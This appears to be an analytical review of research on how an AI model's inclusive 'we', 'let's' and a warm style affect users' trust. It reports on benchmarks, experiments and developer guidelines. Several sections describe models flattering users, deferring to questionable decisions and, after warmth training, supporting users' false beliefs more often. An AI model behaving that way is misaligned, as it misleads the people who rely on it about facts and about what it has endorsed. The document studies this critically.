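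Politeness may become tiresome, even if it helps at first. In *Facial Expressions and Politeness Effect in Foreign Language Training System*, Wang, Johnson and Gratch used software to measure facial muscle movements in videos of 46 people from the Arabic experiment. From the first day to the second, the muscle that pulls up the corners of the mouth became less active in learners with the polite tutor and more active in those with the direct tutor (p = 0.04). The researchers conclude that learners enjoyed polite feedback less as they got to know the tutor.

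One muscle's activity over two days is weak evidence for that conclusion. Another muscle involved in genuine smiles didn't show the same pattern, and the researchers didn't ask learners how well they felt they knew the tutor. They were interested in about nine facial movements. If they tested each one for a change between days, and the movements were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about a third of the time.

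The idea is still worth testing better, because people use assistants for months. According to politeness theory, the closer two people are, the less they need to soften requests. A programmer who has fixed hundreds of bugs with an assistant may find "let's take a look at this together" a waste of time. But in Sela and colleagues' research, bank customers responded better to "we" when they already felt close to the company. The theory and this result are compatible if familiarity makes "we" more acceptable but less necessary.

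Better learning in these experiments isn't evidence of better-calibrated trust, because the tutors taught material with known answers, and a student who followed their advice more readily would usually learn more. By contrast, an assistant may be wrong when it estimates something uncertain, such as a restaurant's profits.

### "We", "I" and "the system"

*Chatbots language design*, the 2021 study that reported a preference for the plural, used answers that professional tourist assistants had typed to visitors in Flagstaff, Arizona. The researchers rewrote these answers in a different style, then asked 178 people to compare pairs of answers and told them that a chatbot would provide the answers. For each pair, participants chose the answer they found more appropriate, more credible or a better experience. They were not asked to choose between "I" and "we". The analysis covers 4,718 choices.

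Participants generally preferred the original answers to the rewritten ones, which used first-person pronouns two to four times as often. The rewriting also changed many other features, so the overall preference is weak evidence about the effect of pronouns.

The researchers used a statistical model to separate the features, and *Chatbots language design* concludes from it that participants liked first-person pronouns. The calculation it describes seems to imply the opposite. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the frequency of pronouns in the rewrite from their frequency in the original. A positive coefficient would mean that the more pronouns the original had compared with the rewrite, the more likely people were to choose the rewrite, which had fewer. The coefficients were positive, from 0.006 to 0.009. Unless the paper describes the calculation wrongly, the result doesn't support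 a preference for either "I" or "we".

The paper also draws its conclusion about "we" indirectly, from participants' liking for first-person pronouns in general. In the rewritten answers, "I" often appeared with "would", as in "I'd suggest". According to the paper, participants disliked words like "would", so "we" must account for that liking. The only direct evidence is a few comments from 12 people who did the task in a laboratory. One said that "I" made the developer seem to be "trying to trick me to think the bot has opinions". Another found "We have 50 miles of trails" more personable than "There are 50 miles of trails".

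That "we" is exclusive, since it refers to the people of Flagstaff and not the visitor, so the comment is not evidence of whether "our plan" makes a user think the chatbot agrees with them.

The evidence about "I" is much better. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 2,165 American adults to four versions of a simulated chatbot. Each participant asked it 20 set questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found" and were otherwise identical. Some participants only read the answers, while others also heard a computer-generated voice read them aloud.

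Overall, "I" made no detectable difference to how human the chatbot seemed, how trustworthy people found it, how accurate they thought its answers were or whether they would check them elsewhere. But participants rated answers about medication as slightly more accurate with "I", and answers about careers as slightly less accurate. On the usual interpretation of the published coefficients, "I" raised the odds of a higher accuracy rating by about 11% for medication and lowered them by about 8% for careers. An 11% increase in the odds would turn a 50% chance into about 52.5%.

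Even these effects may be less certain than they appear. Cohn and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for both, but most of the standard errors in that analysis are about 0.004, while comparable ones in their analysis of perceived risk are 0.02 or 0.03. The participants and questions were the same, so the difference in precision is hard to explain. With the larger standard errors, both results would be close to the usual threshold for significance.

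Cohn and colleagues suggest that "I" might make a chatbot sound like an expert on medication but make career advice sound subjective. They also suggest that participants may have stopped noticing an opening they saw 20 times. The voice, which continued throughout the answer, had a broader effect, making the chatbot seem more human and raising ratings of accuracy.

None of the four versions used "we", so the experiment didn't test its effect. It does give a reason to expect stock phrases to have small effects. If an assistant begins every reply with "Let's dive in", users may soon stop reading the phrase. "Our decision to invest" is harder to skip because it is part of what the reply says about the restaurant.

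The result also suggests that the advantage Packard and colleagues found when human employees said "I" may not apply to chatbots. However, this chatbot used "I" only to introduce information, not to promise to do anything.

### Friendly wording and agreement

A reply such as "We're making a strong move!" is friendly and also agrees with the user. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) tested these two features separately. They asked 224 Americans to discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbot either praised the user or stayed neutral in tone, and either shifted its position to match the user's or kept presenting both sides. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale.

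| Tone | Chatbot agreed with the user | Chatbot presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with users made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic but the neutral one more authentic. This interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.03) but accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one friendly signal as sincere but become suspicious of several together.

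The evidence about trust is less direct. Sun and Wang estimated how much agreement changed trust through its effect on authenticity, and found that it raised trust when the tone was neutral and lowered it when the tone was complimentary. For trust in the chatbot's competence, the effect differed between the two tones by about 0.16 points, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero. Agreement and praise could also affect trust in other ways. Participants felt less irritation and resistance when the chatbot agreed with them (2.09 versus 2.75), and a stronger sense of human contact when it was complimentary (4.10 versus 3.56).

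Participants rated how complimentary, warm and friendly the chatbot was, giving the complimentary version 4.97 and the neutral version 4.81, so they may not have noticed much difference in tone. A stronger contrast might have produced larger or different effects.

Sun and Wang did not vary "we". Their complimentary chatbot used phrases such as "You're absolutely right!", which express alliance with the user without that word. If their explanation is correct, "We're making a strong move!" might make some users suspicious because it combines enthusiasm with agreement. A calmer "OK, let's go ahead with the investment" could be riskier because it also agrees with the user but contains no praise to arouse suspicion. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by adding "we" to both tones.

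The experiment also supports treating perceived endorsement and trust as separate. Participants noticed that the agreeing chatbot was adjusting its opinions to match theirs, which made it seem either more or less authentic, depending on its tone.

### Conversational style and false information

Sun and Wang's chatbots discussed a question on which people reasonably disagree, whereas Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested an assistant that made false claims. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that the two researchers told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list and received incorrect information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

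Participants found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. The researchers think this is because a conversational style weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack intuition and a human touch. They varied the style as a whole, so the result doesn't show whether an inclusive "we" would have the same effect on its own. "Let's look at what might help" sounds more conversational than "The following treatments may help", but it also differs in other ways.

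This experiment comes closer to measuring calibration than the others, because the researchers knew the information was wrong, so believing it more was a mistake. But a conversational style might also make people believe true information more, which this experiment didn't test.

Liao and Sundar also tested ways for users to check the information. Some participants saw only a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before going on, and some could choose whether to click. A fourth group had no way to check. The icon alone didn't make people more skeptical. Trust fell only among those who clicked a button, and nearly half of the participants who had the choice did so. People who choose to check may already be more skeptical, so the difference in trust may not be entirely due to the button. Still, a warning beside a friendly reply is probably much less effective than getting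 users to look at the evidence.

Friendlier wording doesn't always increase trust. *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, by Kellij and Kerstholt, reports an experiment in which 606 Dutch adults watched a video of a first responder asking a chatbot about a fire. The humanlike chatbot wrote full sentences with remarks such as "Good question!", while the machinelike one listed the facts under headings. Averaged across the versions of each style, trust was 4.84 out of 7 for the humanlike chatbot and 4.81 for the machinelike one. With roughly 300 people per style, the experiment was probably large enough to detect a difference of a quarter of a point.

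Both versions opened with the chatbot saying "we have received a report", so the study didn't test the effect of "we". This "we" could include the responder or mean only the control room. The humanlike style may also have been too mild to matter, since participants rated it 3.09 out of 5 for human qualities, compared with 2.86 for the machinelike style.

Participants remembered slightly more details from the machinelike chatbot, possibly because it used fewer words. Trust ratings would not measure this difference. If "let's take a look at this together" adds a line to every reply, users may overlook something more important, such as a warning about the rent.

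These two experiments differ in ways that could explain their different results. Liao and Sundar's participants chose a question and received an answer, while Kellij and Kerstholt's watched someone else's conversation. Kellij and Kerstholt measured trust in the chatbot, whereas Liao and Sundar also measured belief in the information and found an effect on it. Cohn and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of measure matters, because the voice raised ratings of individual answers without changing how trustworthy people found the chatbot overall. An experiment on "we" that measured only trust in the assistant could miss an effect on what users believe.

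### Influence without membership

An AI assistant can influence people who don't see it as part of their group, although social identity theory suggests that "we" works by making them see it that way. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), researchers gave teams of people either a helpful or an unhelpful AI assistant. Teams trusted the unhelpful one less, but it still drew their attention to the aspects of the task it mentioned and affected the words they used. Participants saw the assistant as an outsider, and an analysis of pronouns also suggested this.

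An assistant can influence users even if they give it a low trust rating. A user who regards it as a mere tool may still start calling the investment "the expansion plan" because the assistant does, and may think about the menu instead of the lease because the assistant brought up the menu. Users may pick up "our plan" in the same way, without deciding that the assistant is a partner. The experiment on teams didn't test this, but researchers could look for it by comparing users' messages before and after the assistant starts to say "our".

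*First-Person Plural (Versus Singular) Pronoun Use* (2025) links the use of "we" rather than "I" to seeing AI as more of a threat. This appears to concern people discussing AI, as in "AI could put us out of work", rather than assistants addressing users, so it is not evidence that an assistant's "let's" frightens users.

### Testing an assistant's "we"

None of these experiments isolates the effect of an assistant's inclusive "we", and it isn't clear that anyone has published one that does. McLaren and colleagues came closest with their hints about units, but they measured learning, not trust or perceived endorsement.

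A direct test would be fairly simple to run. Participants could answer questions about a restaurant's accounts with help from an assistant that is right about 70% of the time. One group would see "Let's compare the rent with sales", another "You can compare the rent with sales" and a third "The next step is to compare the rent with sales". The assistant's replies would otherwise be identical, including the errors. Researchers could pay participants for correct answers, to give them a reason to reject bad advice, and record how often each group accepted the assistant's right and wrong answers.

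At the end, participants would say whether they thought the assistant approved of investing in the restaurant, although it had never expressed a view. If more people said yes after "let's", the wording alone would have made the assistant seem to approve. A separate experiment could compare "our decision to invest" with "your decision to invest". Goffman's account suggests that this difference should have a larger effect.

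Researchers would need about 400 people for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in a single trust rating, and about 1,600 for a difference of 0.1. A null result from an experiment the size of the Arabic study would therefore be very weak evidence that the wording has no effect. Participants should also return over several weeks, since two days with a tutor is too short to learn whether people come to like "let's", resent it or stop noticing it.

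## What current models say, and what comes with a warm style

The effect of "we" on users depends partly on how often assistants use it, in which sense, and what else the reply contains. The EUDAIMONIA benchmark measures human "we" but exempts "let's". Other research has found that models trained to sound warmer make more mistakes and accept more of users' false beliefs. This matters for whether users' trust matches the models' reliability, although "we" was only one part of the warm style.

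### How the EUDAIMONIA benchmark works

Huang and colleagues built EUDAIMONIA from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They used three AI models, in order from least to most capable, to find casual conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply broke one of nine rules, such as not flattering users, not claiming to have feelings and not using human "we". After removing duplicates, they had 322 opening messages. AI models also rewrote other real messages to make violations more likely, and the researchers kept 647 of the rewritten messages. When seven people were shown pairs of real and rewritten messages, they correctly picked the real one only 29% of the time, less often than if they had guessed.

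A message may lead a model to break some rules but not others. To find out which, the researchers collected replies to each message from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. If any reply broke a rule, that rule became a check for that message. The 969 messages have 3,147 checks, about three each. For example, a message about a difficult toddler might have checks for flattery and human "we" but none for invented personal details.

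Each of 26 models then wrote one reply to each message, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the reply broke the rules assigned to that message. A model's violation rate is the share of the 3,147 checks that it failed.

The 13.8% rate doesn't show how often models break rules in ordinary conversation, because the researchers chose messages that had already provoked violations. An early filter classed 560,969 WildChat conversations as casual, and only 1,047 candidates, about one in 540, passed all the later filters, though the filters may have missed many violations.

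| Model | Checks failed, opening messages | Opening messages with at least one failure | Checks failed, longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% | 32.2% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 19.2% | 40.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% | 51.0% | 33.7% |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 | 28.6% | 53.1% | 42.6% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 33.6% | 64.1% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 57.2% | 79.2% | 62.6% |

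Grok-3, which came out 19 months before Grok-4.7, had the highest rate on the opening messages, 67.3%. The four newest models date from September 2026, four months after the researchers published the opening messages, so their developers could have trained on those messages. But Grok-4.7 and GPT-6-Astra also had the lowest rates in the longer conversations, which were not public, so their improvement probably isn't just due to familiarity with the test. Rates are higher in the longer conversations partly because a model fails a check if any one of its replies breaks the rule.

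The ranking of the models is more reliable than the percentages. When GPT-5.4 judged the same replies, the rate for Claude-Opus-5.5 was 41.2% instead of 28.5%, but the order of the models hardly changed.

### Human "we" and deference

About 305 of the checks, nearly 10%, concern the rule on human "we". Grok-4.7 failed the smallest share of these, and the worst model's failure rate was 39 percentage points higher. For each of the other eight rules, the gap between the best and worst models was over 50 points.

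On messages about parenting, the 26 models failed an average of 92% of the checks for human "we", perhaps because worried parents often hear reassurance like "we all lose our patience sometimes". The figure covers only messages to which at least one model had already replied with a human "we", so it doesn't show that 92% of parenting advice contains one.

People find human "we" fairly easy to recognize. Two annotators agreed on 19 of 20 sampled replies, and the AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with annotators 87.5% of the time. Deference, where a model goes along with a questionable claim or decision, is harder to judge. Annotators agreed with each other on 80% of sampled replies, and the AI judge agreed with them on only 70%. The lower agreement is unfortunate because deference is the closest of the nine behaviors to endorsing a user's decision.

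Models that flattered users more also tended to defer more, but the correlation was moderate (0.58), so training a model to stop saying "brilliant idea" may not stop it from accepting bad ideas. Deference correlated more strongly (0.87) with failing to tell emotionally attached users that they were talking to an AI. This could mean that presenting a model as a person encourages agreement, but older and weaker models may simply do worse on both.

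Later replies were also more likely to break a rule if the first reply had broken it. The researchers continued 270 conversations for three more exchanges, with an AI model playing the user and three older models replying. When the first reply had broken a rule, a later reply broke it again in 82% of cases, compared with 46% when the first reply had followed the rule. Users who see human "we" at the start of a conversation will therefore probably see it again, and social identity theory predicts that repetition would strengthen its effect.

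### Why the benchmark gives no rate for "let's"

The benchmark doesn't count collaborative "we", so Grok-4.7 could have the lowest rate of human "we" and still use more alliance language than any other model.

The choice of conversations creates another gap. The researchers filtered out programming tasks, factual questions and requests to write or edit text, giving a letter to the user's boss as one example. Their filters would also have removed the restaurant email and most of the debugging in which an assistant might write "let's fix this". Even if the judge had counted "let's", the result would have applied mainly to small talk and personal conversations.

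Researchers could reasonably start by counting uses of "we" in the models' roughly 25,000 replies to the opening messages. They would need to add replies to everyday tasks, then sort each "we" by whom it refers to and what claim it expresses.

### First-person words in moral advice

Ayad and Mitra (2026), in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, counted first-person words in replies to users who asked whether they had been in the wrong. In their example, a man wore a dirty T-shirt to his nephew's birthday party and fell out with his sister-in-law over it. They argue that people who ask an assistant for such a judgment are already treating it, consciously or not, as something with human values.

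The researchers started from posts on a Reddit forum where people ask strangers who was at fault in a dispute. GPT 4.1 Mini used these posts to write 690 new messages, and four models replied. The share of replies with a first-person pronoun ranged from 11.88% for GPT 4.1 Mini to 83.62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These figures combine plural pronouns with "I" and "me", so they give only an upper limit on the share of replies that contained "we". That limit is 11.88% for GPT 4.1 Mini and 83.62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A list of pronouns may also miss "let's", which appears in one of the paper's own examples ("Let's break it down"). Ayad and Mitra's example of "we" is "We like to feel appreciated", where "we" means humans, not the assistant and user as partners.

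First-person pronouns were a poor guide to warmth. Of the four models, GPT 4.1 Mini used them least but scored highest on measures of warmth, closeness and human-sounding style, while Gemini 2.5 Flash used them most and scored lowest. An assistant can write "your feelings are completely valid" without mentioning itself, so a developer who removed every "we" might still have a very warm assistant.

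None of the models refused to discuss who was at fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict in about 65% of its replies, while the other three more often offered advice without one. An AI judge sorted the replies, and the two people who checked a sample agreed with each other only moderately, so the exact percentage is uncertain. The difference matters for perceived endorsement. A reply that says "you did nothing wrong" endorses the user explicitly, but a user who reads "your feelings are valid, let's break it down" could easily infer that the assistant is on their side, even though it gave no verdict.

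All four models are now old, and newer ones may answer differently.

### Partnership without the word "we"

*Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) sorts humanlike behavior in ChatGPT's replies into 17 kinds, in five groups. One kind, "connection-building strategies", creates a sense of partnership through affirmation, inclusive language and cooperative phrasing. It is grouped with other social behaviors, including apologies and questions that keep a conversation going.

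In the main example of connection-building, which contains no "we", a user wanted help with a report on an internship, and ChatGPT replied that it was ready to assist and asked for the details. Karami and colleagues see this as presenting the report as a joint task. That seems a generous reading, since a shop assistant who asks for a customer's shoe size isn't claiming to be a partner. But the example does show that alliance language can be hard to distinguish from ordinary helpfulness, which makes it difficult to count.

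The taxonomy lists what can occur, but the paper doesn't report how often. The sample couldn't have provided good estimates, because the researchers chose half of the 2,000 WildChat replies for containing words such as "I", "you" and "we". They also added replies to 100 prompts designed to draw out humanlike behavior, such as one asking the model to be a child on Christmas morning.

### What happened when researchers trained models to be warm

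A friendly style could change how much users trust a reply, which the experiments on chatbots' wording tested. It could also change how good the reply is, which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

The researchers produced warmer versions of 3,667 replies from real conversations with AI models, keeping the content the same. The rewriting instructions listed inclusive "we" among other signs of warmth. They then trained two Llama models, one Mistral model, one Qwen model, and GPT-4o on the users' messages paired with the rewritten replies. To confirm that training had made the models warmer, they measured how much more likely the models' text would be after "The friend said" than after "The stranger said".

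The original and warm versions then answered four sets of questions with known answers. The warm versions made more mistakes on every set. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the questions. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which are higher than all four averages and presumably describe the worst cases.

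The researchers also added personal remarks or false beliefs to the questions. For example, a user might say they were feeling down, or ask for the capital of France and add that they thought it was London.

| What the user wrote | Extra errors by the warm versions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.8 |
| The question, with admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
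| The question, with sadness | 11.9 |
| The question, with a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Overall, warm versions were about 40% more likely than the originals to support a user's false belief. If the same happened in the restaurant example, the riskiest message would come from a user who was upset about letting their brother down and had also misread the accounts. That user particularly needs correcting, and may also be the most likely to welcome "we'll get through this".

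Several further tests support the conclusion that warmth caused the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations, but with cold replies that were direct, concise and unemotional. The cold versions did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. So the extra training alone didn't cause the warm models' errors.

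Warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

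Errors also rose, though less consistently, when the researchers instructed two of the original models to be warm instead of training them for warmth. When users stated false beliefs, the increase reached 14 points for one model and 12 for the other. A company that adds "be warm and supportive" to its assistant's instructions may therefore make the assistant less accurate.

The main limitation is that all five models date from 2024, and developers have since had time to train models that stay accurate while being friendly. Commercial developers also use more elaborate methods than rewriting a few thousand replies. The experiment shows that warmth can reduce accuracy, but not that every warm assistant is less accurate.

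### What this means for calibration

Calibration would suffer most if a warm style made users more trusting and also made the assistant less accurate. The trusting user in the invented example accepted 95% of right replies and 40% of wrong ones with neutral wording, and 97.5% and 70% with "we". Suppose the assistant's accuracy also falls from 80 right replies in 100 to 73, close to the average drop that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

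| What changes | Right replies from the assistant | Wrong replies accepted | Right answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 8 | 84 |
| Only the user's trust | 80 | 14 | 82 |
| Only the assistant's accuracy | 73 | 11 | 79 |
| Both | 73 | 19 | 76 |

The totals are again based on the assumption that the user finds the right answer half the time after rejecting a reply. When both change, the user accepts more than twice as many wrong replies as at the start.

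No experiment has shown that a friendly style both raises users' trust and lowers the accuracy of the answers those users get. Ibrahim and colleagues tested models without users, and the evidence that a friendly style raises trust is mixed. But the loss of accuracy is a problem even if trust stays the same, because users would be trusting a less reliable assistant as much as before.

The experiment is also weak evidence that "we" itself causes errors. The rewritten replies differed from the originals in many ways, some more obviously connected with error. A model that learns to comfort sad users could learn to avoid contradicting them, but it is less clear why learning to write "let's check the figures" would make it worse at checking them. GPT 4.1 Mini's results in the moral advice study suggest that a model can be warm while rarely saying "we", so the word may not be necessary for the effect.

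Saying "we" could still contribute to a warm model's errors. A model learns from human writing, in which people who say "our plan" usually support the plan, so training it to write "our plan" might also make it more supportive. To find out, researchers could train one copy of a model on replies that add only "we" and "let's", and another on warm replies without either. If errors rose only in the second copy, developers could keep "let's" and focus on the rest of the style. If errors rose in both, developers would have a reason to be wary of "we" even when it misleads no reader.

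### Questions that ask for a verdict

Mistaken endorsement could do the most harm when people bring personal decisions to an assistant. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied how often people do this and whether they ask for a verdict or for help reaching their own. The paper calls a request for a verdict "oracle" use. The table applies the paper's categories to the restaurant example.

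| Task | Oracle use | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | "Is my brother taking advantage of me?" | "What might explain why he asked me?" |
| Judging right and wrong | "Is it selfish to say no?" | "What should I weigh up here?" |
| Choosing what to do | "Should I invest?" | "What are my options?" |
| Expressing oneself | "Write the email telling him yes" | "Make my draft shorter" |

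The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort messages from WildChat and from ThoughtTrace, a smaller collection from 2026. In both collections, users asked for a verdict in over 90% of the messages about understanding people or judging right and wrong. They asked the assistant to decide in about 45% of requests about choosing what to do, and left it to work out what to say in slightly more than half of writing requests. Gemini's labels matched those of human annotators about 73% of the time, with nine labels to choose from.

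An assistant that answers "Should I invest?" with "yes" has endorsed the decision, and changing "you" to "we" adds little to that. The wording can mislead more when the user asks for an email about the restaurant, because the assistant gives no verdict and the user can judge its opinion only from how it writes and what it leaves out. Cheng and colleagues class a request to write a personal message as oracle use because it lets the assistant decide what to include, although they note that delegating writing isn't always a request for judgment.

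Calibration is also harder to measure for these questions. Researchers can't mark an answer to "Is it selfish to say no?" as right or wrong, so they can't compare trust with accuracy as they can for medical questions. They can still check whether users understood what the assistant had and hadn't assessed. A user who thinks the assistant approved of the investment, when it only corrected the spelling, is mistaken whether or not investing was the right decision.

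People may be asking for verdicts more often. Cheng and colleagues analyzed 140,834 messages that 52 Americans sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. Among each person's personal questions, the odds of a request for a verdict rose by about 40% a year, enough to turn a share of 50% into 58%. The average person's total number of messages doubled each year, so requests for verdicts did not become a significantly larger share of all messages.

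These 52 people are not typical users. The researchers chose people who regularly discussed personal matters with an assistant, and most of those who qualified didn't complete the study. In WildChat, which covers many more people over a shorter and earlier period, the overall share of requests for verdicts didn't change significantly.

The donors underestimated how often they asked for verdicts. After seeing an analysis of their own messages, many were surprised and wanted to ask for fewer. People who don't notice that they are asking an assistant to decide may also miss what makes them think it has decided.

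The assistant's behavior may encourage the habit. In a separate set of conversations with 1,015 people, those who had talked with sycophantic or biased models made more oracle requests. In another experiment, people who saw AI as warmer also made more of these requests. If "we" makes an assistant seem warmer, the word could lead people to bring the assistant more decisions and also affect how they read its replies. This is a guess, because neither result came from changing the pronoun.

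WildChat would allow a more direct check, because it contains ChatGPT's replies as well as users' messages. Researchers could compare how often "we" and "our" appear when people ask for a verdict, for options or for a draft, and how often the words imply that the assistant shares in the decision. The donated conversations wouldn't help, because the donors shared only the labels and totals, not the text.

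## What style guidelines say and could say

Developers can tell a model when to say "we", but OpenAI now relies mostly on general values instead of detailed style rules. Researchers have proposed more specific rules. One set forbids "we" only when it means "we humans", while another forbids the word altogether. Developers could also base the rules on what the word means in context, allowing "let's draft it" but not "our decision to invest".

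### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's set of rules for its models. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in February 2025, described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced a substantially reorganized version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version gives models five core values to follow: stay faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's agency, and take care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version also drops most of the rules on style.

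Two of these values are relevant to "we" and "let's". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. That would rule out "we've checked the accounts" if the assistant never saw them, but it hardly applies to a proposal such as "let's draft it". Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A user who wrongly thinks the assistant has vetted an investment understands the choice less well, so this value could count against "let's" in some replies. But the value is broad, and developers could reasonably disagree about how it applies to a single word.

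The new Spec defines care by what the model does, such as attending to people's circumstances and doing work they can rely on. A model could meet that standard in a fairly dry tone. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blog post comparing the old and new versions, criticizes OpenAI for treating its guidance on loving humanity and being curious as only a matter of style and cutting it back.

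Mowshowitz quotes a passage about a similar case, in which a user might later regret sending an angry email. According to the passage, the model can raise such considerations and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as the user's decision. In the restaurant case, an assistant that followed this advice would mention the risk to the savings and still write the email, with a "yes" no more hesitant than the user asked for. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The restaurant case is harder than the angry email because the user may already have thought about it for months.

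OpenAI has also tried to reduce agreement and flattery directly. In August 2026 it clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). On the day it published the new Spec, it also made GPT-6 less flattering on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The main GPT-6 model on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans didn't change. The notes on that update don't mention pronouns. A less flattering model might replace "we're making a strong move" with "we're investing in the restaurant", which drops the praise but still implies that the model shares in the decision.

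Anthropic is more open to human likeness. *Claude's constitution* discusses the company's model in terms such as "virtue" and "wisdom". Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts because it learned from human text, and thinks that encouraging "certain human-like qualities may be actively desirable". This doesn't mean Claude may use "we" to include itself among humans. A model can be honest or patient in a recognizably human way and still write "most people get nervous about money".

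### The Social AI Design Code

Huang and colleagues' benchmark measures how well models follow the Social AI Design Code, which they developed after two listening sessions with more than 30 psychologists and refined with trust-and-safety staff at several AI companies. The code forbids "we" when the word implies that the model is human, but allows it for joint work and for references to the conversation so far.

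Other rules in the code restrict some of the phrases that the pronoun rule exempts. One is against "engagement hooks", meaning tactics that prolong a conversation or bring users back for more than they asked for. Its examples include "Let's do it again soon!" and "We should talk about this next time". Another rule treats "our relationship" as a sign of romantic bonding. Whether the code allows "we" therefore already depends partly on what the word means in context. The exercise coach Laura's question "when can we get together again?" might have been allowed, because the rule on invitations to return exempts those tied to a concrete task.

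An informed adult can override the code's defaults, for example by asking for role play. Someone preparing for a difficult family conversation could have the model play their sister, and "we never talk about money" would then be acceptable. Under the code, though, the model should break character if the user shows signs of depending on it. The benchmark's test is looser, exempting any user who explicitly asks for a human persona, regardless of whether they are an adult or understand the request.

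The evidence for the pronoun rule is thin. Huang and colleagues worked with attorneys working on lawsuits over young users who died by suicide or became involved in inappropriate sexual relationships with chatbots. They acknowledge that these cases are too few to establish the risk statistically, and they don't claim that any single violation harms a user. To support the principle behind the rule, they cite Cohn and colleagues, whose experiment found that a voice affected users but "I" made almost no difference. The better argument for the rule is that a "we" that counts the assistant as human is false and easy to replace.

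### Whether the law applies

Lawmakers have concentrated on companion chatbots. Huang and colleagues cite bills in New York and Nebraska as signs of concern about how artificial friends affect young people. The Nebraska bill, the Saving Human Connection Act, was introduced in January 2026. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025.

A law requiring chatbots to disclose that they are software might cover a "we" that implies the speaker is human, but probably not "let's draft it", which doesn't imply that. Rules against misleading customers could be more relevant to a "we" that refers to the company. For example, an insurer's assistant might write "we looked into your claim" when only software did. Changing "we" to "our team" would be even more misleading.

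### Avoiding "we" altogether

*Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (Miller, 2026) proposes removing signs of identity from the output of AI programming tools. Miller argues that these tools, like compilers and debuggers, shouldn't present themselves as colleagues, because when they do, programmers respond to the tool's tone when they should be checking its work. "I've fixed the bug" suggests that someone has confirmed the fix, whereas "Applied patch to line 42" gives the programmer a specific line to check.

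Miller wrote seven rules, the first of which bans "I", "we", "my", "our" and "let's". The others ban:

- emotional words, such as "unfortunately"
- hedges, such as "it seems like"
- preferences, such as "it would be better to"
- references to earlier remarks, such as "as mentioned"
- conversational openings, such as "so the issue is"
- greetings and pleasantries

The ban on "as mentioned" conflicts with the Social AI Design Code, which allows "as we discussed".

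To test the rules, Miller gave Claude Sonnet 4 a set of 30 programming tasks 13 times with the rules and 13 times without, for 390 conversations of each kind. Each conversation also included a short follow-up message from the user. The rules reduced the number of banned expressions from 1,233 to 33. First-person words fell from 735, about two per conversation, to one, though the count doesn't separate "let's" from "I".

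This shows that developers can remove the wording with a short instruction, at least from one model that is now old, but not that removing it helps anyone. The software counted mostly the same expressions that the instructions had banned, so the drop mainly measures how well the model followed them. Replies were also 49% shorter, and Miller didn't check whether they had lost explanations or warnings as well as conversational wording. The experiment also didn't include programmers who might have checked the output more carefully. Miller calls for a study to test this.

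A total ban is much easier to enforce than a rule that depends on meaning. A simple filter can find "let's", but it can't detect whether "we" implies that the assistant shared in a decision. A notice saying "I am an AI" may not be enough either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) argues that people may respond to fluent text as if it came from a humanlike mind even when they know it came from software, and compares this with seeing faces in clouds. If this is right, it makes sense to change the text itself.

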